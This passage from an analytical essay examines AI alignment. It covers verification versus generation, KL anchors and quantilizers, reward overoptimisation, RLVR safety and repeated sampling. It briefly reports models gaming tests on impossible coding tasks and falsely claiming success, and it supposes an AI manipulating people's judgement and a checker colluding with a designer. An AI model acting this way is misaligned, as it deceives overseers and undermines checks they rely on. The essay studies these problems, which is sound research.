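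Christiano's argument is the stronger one for software, because someone who alleges a flaw can prove it by breaking into the system. But a third reader noticed that his answer doesn't cover what happens when an AI stops reporting flaws. Even if people have confirmed and fixed every flaw it reported, they still have to decide whether to believe that none remain. Similarly, someone can show that a plan hides a dangerous message by producing the message, but there may be no short way to show that a plan hides nothing.

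To claim that an output is useful is often to claim that something exists, such as a pair of factors or a molecule that kills a virus, while to claim that it is safe is usually to claim that nothing harmful exists anywhere in the output or its effects. The same output can therefore be easy to check for usefulness and very hard to check for danger, which would give a low e and a high f.

Wentworth extended the argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) to household goods such as his keyboard, chair and refrigerator. He expects most of them to have flaws he would gladly have paid to avoid. For example, a desk and screen may hold his neck at a bad angle, but the soreness comes much later and he doesn't connect it with the desk. Buyers don't notice such flaws, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He thinks alignment research done by AI would be flawed in the same way.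 Readers objected that trying out a chair is still far easier than making one, and that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is easy, when the usual claim is only that checking is easier than producing.

The objection is correct, but safety depends on the absolute claim. As Wentworth says, a single property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't check it. Suppose a design takes a thousand years of expert work to produce and ten to check. Checking is a hundred times easier, but the reviewers could still miss one danger in ten, when an acceptable miss rate might be one in a thousand or lower.

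How hard an output is to check, compared with producing it, also varies a great deal from task to task. Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it.

### A cancer cure and a game of chess

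*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post by the forum writer Raemon, paraphrases a conversation with Wentworth about an AI that only writes plans. Wentworth makes much the same argument as Bensinger, about a list of every possible plan for curing cancer. Wentworth argues that most of the plans that work involve acquiring resources and power, and that most ways of doing that conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and few plans happen to be compatible with them. The hard part is therefore finding a plan that cures cancer without violating those values. The argument doesn't assume that the AI wants anything.

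Raemon considers whether a researcher could read the plans and discard the hostile ones. The researcher might not recognise them, and might have to read a huge number before reaching a good one. If the system proposes a thousand hostile plans for every good one, a researcher who misses only one hostile plan in a thousand will accept as many hostile plans as good ones.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for each task, but it is clearly wrong about chess, where programs beat grandmasters without seizing power. Its form therefore can't show whether it is right about curing cancer. Ngo guessed that an AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis safely. He thought the relevant question was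 how dangerous the *first* AI able to do a task would be, not what an unlimited optimiser would do with the same task.

The most useful answer in the comments is that chess programs are safe because they can only output chess moves and their developers can state the goal exactly. Developers can similarly restrict a mathematical system to proofs. A system that knew about the wider world and could propose any plan for beating a grandmaster might suggest drugging him. On this account, the danger depends on both how hard the task is and how much of the world an output can affect. The search for a cancer cure may also have a restricted version, such as a system that proposes only molecules, but it isn't clear whether that would be enough.

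Another commenter pointed out that plans for hard tasks are usually too long to write down. Even in chess, nobody can list in advance a reply to every possible move. A biology project branches with each experimental result, and some results would change how the researchers think about the problem. An AI asked for such a plan could propose running another AI that makes decisions along the way, but then people would have to check that AI. Or it could recommend one step at a time, and people might not understand the reason for any step. The commenter allowed that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might cure cancer without such a plan.

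Chess also offers an example of how people might keep control of each step. In a separate LessWrong discussion of quantilizers, a commenter asked whether a system could reach superhuman performance by passing only through states that people recognise as good. Chess engines win partly with moves that many people think are bad, but the commenter found it plausible that an engine limited to moves that a group of players recognised as good could still beat every player in the group. The reply was that, at each stage, the engine could find a short sequence of moves to a position that its user judges to be good but would have needed luck to reach. Over a whole game, this would add up to play well above the user's level, though below that of an unrestricted engine.

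If that is right, human approval doesn't limit a system to human results. But people may approve a good move for the wrong reasons. The commenter suspected that this would be common in chess, because an engine sees so much further than its users. A misjudged chess move can lose only a game, but outside chess a series of approved steps could lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved, much as the trading program's ordinary trades could spell out dangerous software. Nobody in the discussion had tested such an engine.

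### What a check can cover

These examples suggest sorting outputs by how much of their effect a check can reach.

| What the check is about | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal truth | A proof, or code with a full specification | Mistakes in the statement or specification |
| Behaviour under test | A program that passes its test suite | Rare conditions that nobody tested |
| A result seen only after acting | A new drug, or a claim that a new AI is safe | Harm done by the trial itself |
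| Effects on people and institutions | A business strategy or a proposed law | Harm that people don't recognise, including damage to their own judgement |

The verifier reply succeeds for formal truth. A proof checker applies fixed rules, so people can know that a theorem follows from its axioms without predicting what will happen in the world. If they choose the theorem themselves and see only whether the checker accepted a proof, the output can hardly affect them in any other way. The main weakness is the statement to be proved. As slides from a University of Waterloo course put it, "You can only verify what you have specified." A specification for a sorting program can be complete if it requires the output to contain the same items in the right order, but a specification for a secure program has to anticipate every kind of attack.

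Proofs may also be worth less than they seem. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are by-products. Yudkowsky's side would add that theorems don't save the world. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* tries to show that they could, by adapting an earlier plan for an AI that answers questions. The plan is to earn over $100 billion with the AI's help, fund an international organisation that watches for dangerous AI research, and persuade the researchers to stop. To invite improvements, its author had called the earlier version stupid. People could check every proof in such a scheme, but not the surveillance or persuasion on which it mostly depends.

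When behaviour is tested, the reply succeeds for usefulness but only partly for safety. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable it is. A task is highly verifiable if everyone agrees on which solutions are good, and if checks are fast, accurate, easy to run in large numbers, and give scores that rank better attempts above worse ones. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones, a type of problem on which Google's AlphaEvolve has done well. Willison (2025) quotes a similar view from Andrej Karpathy, who calls verifiability the most predictive feature of a task, because a system can practise whatever it can attempt, restart and score many times.

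Tests are much worse at finding hidden dangers. The Waterloo slides give the example of a program with a section that runs only if a scrambled version of the input equals 10. If the scrambling can produce about 4.3 billion values, a million random tests have roughly a one in 4,300 chance of reaching that section. Developers can reduce the problem by restricting the form of the output. For instance, many websites accept comments in a simple markup language but not in full HTML, because harmful HTML is hard to distinguish from harmless HTML.

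Systems may also learn to satisfy the test instead of doing the task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from two developers. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

When people can see a result only after acting, the reply depends on how much harm a failure would do. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 note from a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a tradeoff between direct evidence and safe evidence. Testing a drug in a petri dish harms nobody but may not predict what it does in people. Giving it to patients provides direct evidence but could kill them. Medicine manages this tradeoff with trials that grow in stages, which could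 show that a strange cancer drug works even if nobody could tell from its formula.

The same approach may not work for a claim that a superintelligent AI is safe. The direct test is to run the system, and if the claim is false there may be no second attempt. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has usually recovered from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Christiano agrees that people have to get the critical attempt right, but he expects them to learn a great deal beforehand from small models of the ways alignment can fail. The approach therefore works for most medicine and engineering, but for an irreversible first use it works only as well as the smaller trials predict the large one.

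The reply is weakest for effects on people and institutions. People often disagree about what would count as success, and the people judging the output are among those it affects. One reader of the cancer dialogue wondered whether an AI asked for a poem as good as Shakespeare's might find it easier to manipulate people into praising its poem than to write one that good. Wentworth says he couldn't recognise a correct proof that a particular refrigerator best served his long-term values, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to check the assumptions. Trying a new policy in one district of a city can answer part of the question, but it won't show effects that appear only once the whole country has adapted to the policy.

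### Dividing the work and checking it with AI

People might avoid the hardest checks by building large projects from proofs, tested code and small experiments. Christiano expects early powerful systems to work roughly this way. Developers would train them on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine their skills in large projects, at first with many people involved. AI can also help with checking. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike discusses a model that writes an entire code base, too large for people to review reliably. If another model points out possible bugs, a person can confirm each one far more easily than they could find it themselves.

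Yudkowsky objects that a sufficiently capable checker might cooperate with the designer, for example in return for a share of the designer's gains. Such cooperation matters only when the checker reports nothing, since a person can confirm a reported bug without trusting whoever found it. Developers can plant errors and count how many a checker misses, and Bowkis and colleagues propose such exercises for AI-written research. The count estimates f for the kinds of error that people think to plant.

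Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also doubt that dividing the work removes the need for hard judgements. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new AI is secretly working against them. They can break the question into parts, but one part may be how far experimental results from a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to the new AI. Experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question.

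Combining the partial answers is a further problem. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the new AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If half of each paper's risk comes from an assumption they all share, the chance is about one in twenty. Papers by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods for combining answers don't handle this well.

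They also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than human ones, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some mistakes will be ones that people don't think to look for. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the researchers are testing for.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more optimistic because he thinks doing the work in the right order can help. Some alignment research aims to improve a number, and some is ordinary science or mathematics, which people have a good record of evaluating. The rest is conceptual. People can evaluate it only by thinking about it, as in philosophy, where their record is much weaker. Carlsmith would first automate the research that experiments and formal methods can check, then use it to develop better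 ways of checking the conceptual research. One way is to study how an AI behaves on tasks where checks are strong to predict how it will behave where they are weak.

Carlsmith admits that AI assistance may have limits, and he finds it hard to imagine that it could enable average online crowdworkers to evaluate new work in string theory. He takes some comfort that weak evaluation also limits profitable uses of AI, which gives companies a reason to improve it. But most research that makes AI more capable is easy to score, so by Wei's law it should advance faster than research that is hard to check. Carlsmith's order of work therefore needs time, and he considers it extremely important that developers hold back more capable systems to provide it.

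## Experiments on what anchors cost and protect

Experiments can show how much an anchor reduces an AI's usefulness and how much harm it prevents, at least for tasks that are safe to run. Early experiments used simple video games, and later ones measured how far language models move from their starting point during training.

### Quantilizers in three games

In 2019, Carey gave game-playing systems an easily exploited proxy reward and judged them by a true score they did not receive.

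| Game | Proxy reward | True score | What a reward maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

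People played 901 games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball to supply the demonstrations. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate the top fraction q. He tried values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01.

The quantilizers beat the reward maximiser in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than the imitator, because the people who leaned furthest forward also tended to play well. Larger values of q gave little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true for the reward maximiser in every game but for imitation only in Hopper.

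These results don't match the theory. Quantilizers have a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because it is the only game that caps hidden benefits, yet they did best in Hopper. A shortage of data may partly explain this. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 games in Hopper but only four in Video Pinball, which is very little for a network to learn from. The shortage would be far worse for rare outputs, since a developer would need about a million demonstrations to expect one example of a one-in-a-million success.

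### True reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of distance from the prior in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

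The true reward first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. If x is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the curves are close to

- x(a − bx) for best-of-N, and
- x(a − b log x) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, best-of-N reaches its highest true reward at 6.25 nats. At 25 nats, the system is no better than it was at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats.

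In this experiment, an anchor that stops the system at the peak does not reduce usefulness, because the outputs get worse beyond that point. The quality of the reward model limits usefulness. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the true reward peaked later and higher. The objection to anchoring is therefore strongest where the score is accurate enough to make moving far from the prior worthwhile.

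KL divergence from the original model is a poor guide to how much optimisation has taken place. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-N to reach the same true reward, but the two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase the KL divergence without affecting any reward, while a small, well-aimed change can transform its behaviour. The Mixtral teacher that learned to stay silent is an example of such a small change.

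A KL penalty did not improve the results either. It raised the proxy reward at a given distance but left the true reward unchanged. Otherwise, it only made the system stop moving sooner, which ending the training early would also have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how much the model can change at each step. This limit seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than an explicit penalty did, and they don't know why.

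Larger language models gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more, though the researchers compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but none of these GPT-3 models could deliberately manipulate its reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down for models that can.

### What later work adds to the curve

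Some newer methods train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise too. The formula for reinforcement learning fits their results well, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

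How far a system can usefully move also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model this as a choice among responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If people have compared M pairs of responses, the average improvement over the prior is at most

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2rM))),

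where K is the KL budget and r is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget does not raise this limit, and the system starts to exploit errors in the reward model.

They tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted. If r is 1, the formula implies that 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 37%.

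Under the formula, finding rare outputs with a learned reward takes a very large number of comparisons. To benefit fully from the 13.8 nats that make a one-in-a-million output certain, developers would need at least 500,000 comparisons, even if every response were relevant. For a one-in-a-billion output, they would need about 500 million. These figures are rough, because the model assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside the pair, whereas real reward models generalise. The experiments of Aouad and colleagues also used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they don't show how a trained system would behave.

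### Safety after training on verifiable tasks

An automatic check avoids many of the errors of a learned reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. Cho, Song and colleagues argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) that RLVR can improve a model's reasoning without making it less safe.

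Their theory groups a model's responses to a prompt into "token paths", which are patterns that a response can follow. They assume that each path has a fixed chance g of solving the task and a fixed chance s of being safe. As before, the best policy under a KL penalty weights each path by w = e^(g/β). The model's average safety then changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where the covariance and the average are those of the starting model. The covariance is positive if the safer paths are also more successful, and negative if the more dangerous ones are. If safety and success are statistically independent, it is zero, so training does not change the model's safety at all.

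Suppose that one response in a thousand is dangerous and one in a million solves the task. If danger is independent of success, one solution in a thousand is dangerous, and a model that learns to solve the task every time is as safe as before. But if useful and dangerous solutions are equally common (u = d), the same training raises the chance of danger from 0.1% to 50%. Independence is plausible for school mathematics, where harmful text doesn't help find the answer. For superhuman tasks, independence contradicts the second premise of the objection to anchoring, so the theorem can't settle the dispute.

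Cho and colleagues also give a bound for cases without independence. They prove that the average safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which they define without the factor of ½ used earlier. Now suppose that training makes the model produce only one kind of output, with prior probability p, and keeps the prior's proportions within that kind. The outputs in it become 1/p times likelier and all others disappear, so the divergence is

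p(1/p − 1)² + (1 − p) = 1/p − 1.

| Prior probability (p) | Bound on the change in safety | Largest change possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One in a million | About 1,000 | Almost 1 |

Safety can never change by more than 1, so the bound gives no information when p is one half or less. A tighter bound would help at moderate values of p but not for rare outputs. If the model now produces only outputs that it used to produce once in a million times, its earlier safety record is almost no evidence about its new behaviour.

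To test the theory, Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR-trained models with the versions they started from. All six were Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics or code by Cho's team or others. The team also tested two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on worked solutions. The safety tests used 1,418 prompts from five benchmarks covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety, harmful questions and a broad mixture of harmful requests. One model scored each reply's harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another classified the reply as harmful or not.

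Averaged across all the tests, the share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by about 25 points after fine-tuning on worked solutions. The changes varied widely between models, as the results on the biggest benchmark show.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B | RLVR, REINFORCE++ algorithm | 62.6% | 38.0% |
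| Math-7B | RLVR, GRPO algorithm | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| 7B base model | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| 7B assistant | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| 7B assistant | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| 32B assistant | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| 32B assistant | Worked solutions (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| 32B assistant | Worked solutions (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

On this benchmark, RLVR reduced harmful replies only in the mathematics model, which already gave them most of the time. The rate rose in the other four cases, including all three that started from an assistant. Most of these increases were small, but the rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large to be chance. The results therefore support the claim that RLVR does much less damage than training on worked solutions, but not that it does none.

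Even the first claim needs care, because some of the difference in safety may reflect how much each model changed rather than the training method. The models fine-tuned on worked solutions learned far more than the 32B model trained with RLVR. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, their accuracy rose from 13.3% to 60.0% and 53.3%, while the RLVR model reached only 16.7%.

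The experiment also can't show that the anchor kept the models safe, because Cho and colleagues never removed the KL penalty or varied it systematically. The penalties appear to have been 0.001 or less. By the earlier formula, even a penalty of 0.001 lets an output become up to e^1000 times more likely at the optimum, so it rules out almost nothing. If anything kept the models near their starting point, it was more likely the researchers' decision to stop training early.

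The theorem compares safety and success on the *same* prompt, but the researchers trained the network on mathematics and code and then measured safety on harmful requests. Any change in safety therefore depends on how the network generalises from mathematics and code to harmful requests, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Why developers drop or reset the penalty

Many reasoning models learn through GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its standard form includes a KL penalty. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some researchers now advocate dropping this penalty because they consider it too conservative for models that reason at length.

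*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and academic partners, drops the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The developers say that a reasoning model can move a long way from that point during training, so a penalty meant for ordinary assistants is unnecessary. Their model's accuracy on the AIME maths exam rose from nearly zero to 50%, three points above an earlier DeepSeek model, with half as many training steps. But dropping the penalty may not have contributed to this gain. The developers list the effects of five other changes, which together raised accuracy from 30% to 50%, and don't report a run that isolates the penalty.

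The French company Mistral also removed the penalty for its first reasoning models. *Magistral* (2025) explains that the model moved far from the reference anyway, and that keeping a copy of the reference in memory wasn't worth the computing it required. Training on mathematics and code often led to answers that mixed English, Chinese and Russian, which the developers corrected with a small extra reward for staying in one language. In effect, they replaced a general anchor with a check for one kind of drift, and such checks work only for kinds of drift that someone has noticed.

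Both recipes keep a weaker restraint called clipping, which limits how far each round of training can raise the probability of a word or part of a word. Training commonly stops reinforcing one once its probability has risen by 20% in a round. *DAPO* raises this limit to 28% because the lower one holds back rare but promising steps, and accuracy rose by two points with this change. Clipping compares the model only with its own recent version, so the increases compound from round to round. If every round reached the limit, a one-in-a-million choice could become nearly certain after 76 rounds at 20%, or 56 at 28%.

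In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA kept the penalty but made it very small (0.0001). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction-following. Under standard GRPO with no penalty, the model soon settled on a narrow range of answers, which left it little new to learn from. Adding the small penalty reduced this problem, as did *DAPO*'s looser clipping, and the final recipe used both. They suggest that removing the penalty suits base models, whereas their own model could already reason coherently and so had more existing ability to lose.

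As training went on, even this small penalty came to dominate the objective, and the model's updates shrank. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the reference several times with a recent version of the model. In one case, continued training had caused a sharp drop in programming scores, and the replacement restored them. The researchers also reset the training algorithm's internal state at the same time, so the improvement may not be due to the new reference alone.

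As with repeated quantilizing, each reset lets the model move further from the original. Measuring against the original model would prevent this but would bring back the slowdown that Liu and colleagues were trying to avoid.

In theory, a tiny penalty may help with little loss of performance. When every answer scores 0 or 1, as β shrinks, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to its correct answers. This policy succeeds almost every time, keeps the variety of the original answers and leaves the ratio d/u unchanged. With no penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores just as well in training, even if that answer is dangerous.

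Correct answers need not take a model far from its starting point either. If the starting model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, the minimum movement needed to make it succeed half the time is 1.6 nats. So when developers report that a model has moved a long way, much of that distance may come from longer answers, changes of style or inefficient training. An ideal anchor could allow the same gains with less movement, but current training methods fall far short of that.

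*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) tries to raise the ceiling by reversing the direction of the KL divergence. The reversed penalty has the weakness described earlier for models trained on human data, because it barely penalises behaviour that the reference never shows. A model could show such behaviour half the time and incur a penalty of only 0.69 nats. This makes new solutions easier to find, but the anchor then offers little protection against new dangers.

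Developers have more reason to keep the KL penalty when answers can't be checked reliably. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) covers training that rewards a model for its own confidence. A KL penalty of 0.005 moderately reduced the resulting collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models' written reasoning shrinks on tasks without verifiable answers, and that a stronger KL penalty helped preserve it. By contrast, the main experiments in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reward models for solving puzzles with checkable answers and use no KL penalty.

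These choices suggest that a fixed anchor slows long training on verifiable tasks. The drawbacks of a *weak* penalty seem small, however, and the one direct comparison, by Liu and colleagues, favoured keeping it. Nobody in this group tested a KL budget tight enough to serve as a safety guarantee. The developers' stated reasons for keeping or dropping the penalty concern accuracy, stability and computing resources, not catastrophic behaviour.

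None of the experiments involves outputs that are both superhuman and potentially catastrophic. Carey's quantilizers copied human players, and the harmful replies that Cho and colleagues counted are kinds that people already write. The mathematics problems in the training recipes come with known answers, so someone had solved them before the model did. The experiments therefore do not measure u, d or their ratio for the outputs central to the dispute.

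## Experiments on finding rare solutions by sampling and checking

A verifier can only find solutions that a model produces. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct. Coverage kept growing with the number of attempts for almost every model tested.

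| Task | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Real software issues (SWE-bench Lite) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |

With repeated attempts, the weaker DeepSeek model solved more of the software issues than the best system of the time, which solved 43% in one attempt. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

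Two of these results look better than they are. The 57% on MATH comes from a very small model, and the benchmark checks only the final answer, so lucky guesses probably account for much of it. The software result relies on the benchmark's tests to pick the correct attempt, and a developer fixing a new bug rarely has tests that good.

### How rare the solutions are

An average success rate hides large differences between problems. Iyengar reanalysed these samples and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on 27% of its attempts at MATH problems, on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten attempts each. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never succeeds on 44 of the 128 problems.

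Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, explain how differences in success rate between problems shape the growth of coverage. On many benchmarks, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−α), where α is usually between 0 and 1. This happens if the share of problems with a success rate below p grows as p^α. If α is 0.5 and 10% of problems have a success rate below one in 10,000, then about 1% have a success rate below one in a million, and a hundredfold increase in attempts solves about nine-tenths of the remaining problems.

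When α is below 1, the average number of attempts needed per problem is infinite in theory, because the hardest problems can use up any number of attempts. Meir and colleagues recommend trying each problem once and sending failures to the back of the queue. That helps a developer who wants to solve as many problems as possible, but not one who needs the answer to a particular problem, such as how to cure a disease.

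The formula also doesn't guarantee that every problem can be solved in a practical number of attempts. The eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested solved none of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts. An experiment of this size also can't reveal much about outputs as rare as one in a million, since it has only a 1% chance of including one. But AlphaCode, an earlier programming system, kept improving up to a million attempts per problem, which suggests that some correct programs are about that rare.

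### Why voting and reward models stall

On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose the right answer without an answer key, using a majority vote, a reward model's scores, and a vote weighted by those scores. The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Voting fails because a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts doesn't change which answer is the most common. The reward model's failure is more surprising, since it could in principle recognise a rare correct solution. To check whether right answers came from correct reasoning, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school mathematics problems that had reached the right answer. The reasoning was correct in over 90% of them. On the five hardest problems, 11 of the 15 solutions were sound and one was not.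 The other three were for a problem whose answer key was wrong.

Later scoring methods can do better. Iyengar looked at Weaver, a method that combines the scores of many weak verifiers. When Weaver chose among 4 to 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem, it was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. But on the science questions in GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single judge. A developer can't assume that a scorer that works in one subject will work in another.

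Exact checkers don't stall in this way. Some of the mathematics problems asked for proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies every step, so each gain in coverage on those problems is a gain in problems solved. Software tests are close to exact checkers but have faults. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. A faulty program can pass such a test by luck, and repeated sampling makes this more likely. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected programs that the dataset lists as correct, which wastes attempts but doesn't let faulty programs through.

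### The ceiling that false positives impose

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its program passed the tests. They used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and the researchers then checked the accepted programs against much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Most models made 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem and 50 at each MBPP problem.

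As the earlier formula predicts, success levels off at the share of accepted programs that are correct. If a strong model's success rate in one attempt is above that level, the weak model can't catch up even with unlimited computing. Several models couldn't catch up with GPT-4o for this reason. Weaker models' accepted programs were also wrong more often, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families.

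Typical faults were easy to miss. One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list, and one model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers. The program passed the original tests because those tests contained only whole numbers. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than the correct ones, for instance because they ignored instructions about naming variables.

Most of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems, less than 90% of the programs that passed the tests were correct. The true error rates may be higher, because Stroebl and colleagues assumed that any program that passed the larger test suites was correct.

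They then asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. With few attempts, most accepted programs come from easy problems and are correct. A problem still unsolved after several attempts is probably hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

They illustrate this with a simple model based on the results for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of problems are easy. The generator solves easy problems 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of all wrong programs. After one rejection, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 42% to 83%. The table shows what each further attempt adds if the tests rejected all the earlier ones. The last column gives the most harm a wrong program can do, as a multiple of the value of a correct one, for the attempt to still be worthwhile.

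| Attempt | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| Second | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| Third | 15% | 21% | 0.7 |

The best policy is to stop after one attempt if a wrong program does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, and not to try at all if it does ten times as much harm. In the actual HumanEval results, when the ratio was four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models that Stroebl and colleagues examined. They warn, however, that the pattern varies between models. With more attempts, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, so more attempts were worthwhile for the Code Llama models when errors did little harm. They found no clear reason for the difference.

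The small numbers come from mixing easy and hard problems, so they don't transfer directly to a search for one-in-a-million solutions, where every problem is hard from the start. In that search, extra attempts are worthwhile only if u times the value of a success exceeds e times the harm from an error. If e is 25%, the harm from an error must be less than 1/250,000 of the value of a success. Otherwise each attempt loses value on average, no matter how many the developer can run.

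### Strong models' errors pass more often

Iyengar measured a different quantity on the same HumanEval data, the false positive rate e, which is the share of *wrong* programs that pass. It ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, one of the weaker models, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rate rose with ability, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

The finding that weak models' accepted programs are wrong more often is consistent with strong models' errors being harder to catch, because strong models make far fewer errors. Suppose a weak model writes 50 correct programs and 950 wrong ones, and 1.5% of the wrong ones pass. About 14 of the 64 accepted programs are then wrong, or 22%. If a strong model writes 900 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, and 31% of the wrong ones pass, 31 of its 931 accepted programs are wrong, or 3%.

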